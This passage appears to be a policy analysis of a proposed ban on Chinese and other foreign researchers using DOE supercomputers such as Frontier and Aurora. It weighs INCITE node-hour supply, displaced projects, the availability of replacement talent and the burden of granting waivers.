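Argonne's machines provided 70.1 million node-hours in 2025, and Frontier can in principle supply about 82 million a year. INCITE usually gets 60 percent of the combined total, which would be about 91 million node-hours. Applicants for 2026 therefore asked for roughly one and a half times what the programme could give them.

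If an excluded researcher leads a project, its computer time can go to another project. Reviewers turned down 68 proposals for 2026, and some were presumably almost as good as the weakest winners. If a Chinese professor on a work visa lost her award, science would lose only the difference in value between her project and the best rejected one.

A ban would free very little computing time, because most of the people it removed would belong to projects that would continue without them. The three foreign-led awards total only 2.8 million node-hours on Frontier and Aurora, about 3 percent of INCITE's supply, and none of their leaders works in a country that the bill covers. Node-hours are the scarce resource at these centres, and closing a Chinese postdoc's account while the project continues doesn't free any for an American applicant.

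It is harder to tell whether laboratories and research groups could find other people with the same skills. Competition for computing time doesn't show whether they could. Some US researchers seem to be looking for work. According to AAU, a programme at Aix-Marseille University in France drew 300 applications from the United States for 15 funded places, but it is unclear how many of the applicants could tune a fusion code for Frontier. DOE could settle much of this by publishing how many qualified American and allied candidates apply for each post at the computing centres, and how long the posts stay empty.

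Another reply is that the Secretary of Energy could grant waivers to keep exceptional people. DOE would probably grant more than the three it has allowed at the weapons laboratories, because the GATE Act's test is looser. But if 500 of NERSC's graduate students are Chinese and one in ten deserved a waiver, the Secretary would have to sign 50 certifications for students at a single centre. A ban would, however, free counterintelligence officers from reviewing most Chinese applications, which might shorten vetting for everyone else.

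Exceptional people are also hard to recognise early. The Secretary can cite a prize-winning professor's record to Congress, but a second-year doctoral student has perhaps one paper and a supervisor's letter. A waiver also can't keep students who never apply, and those from the best universities were the most likely to stay away after 2016.
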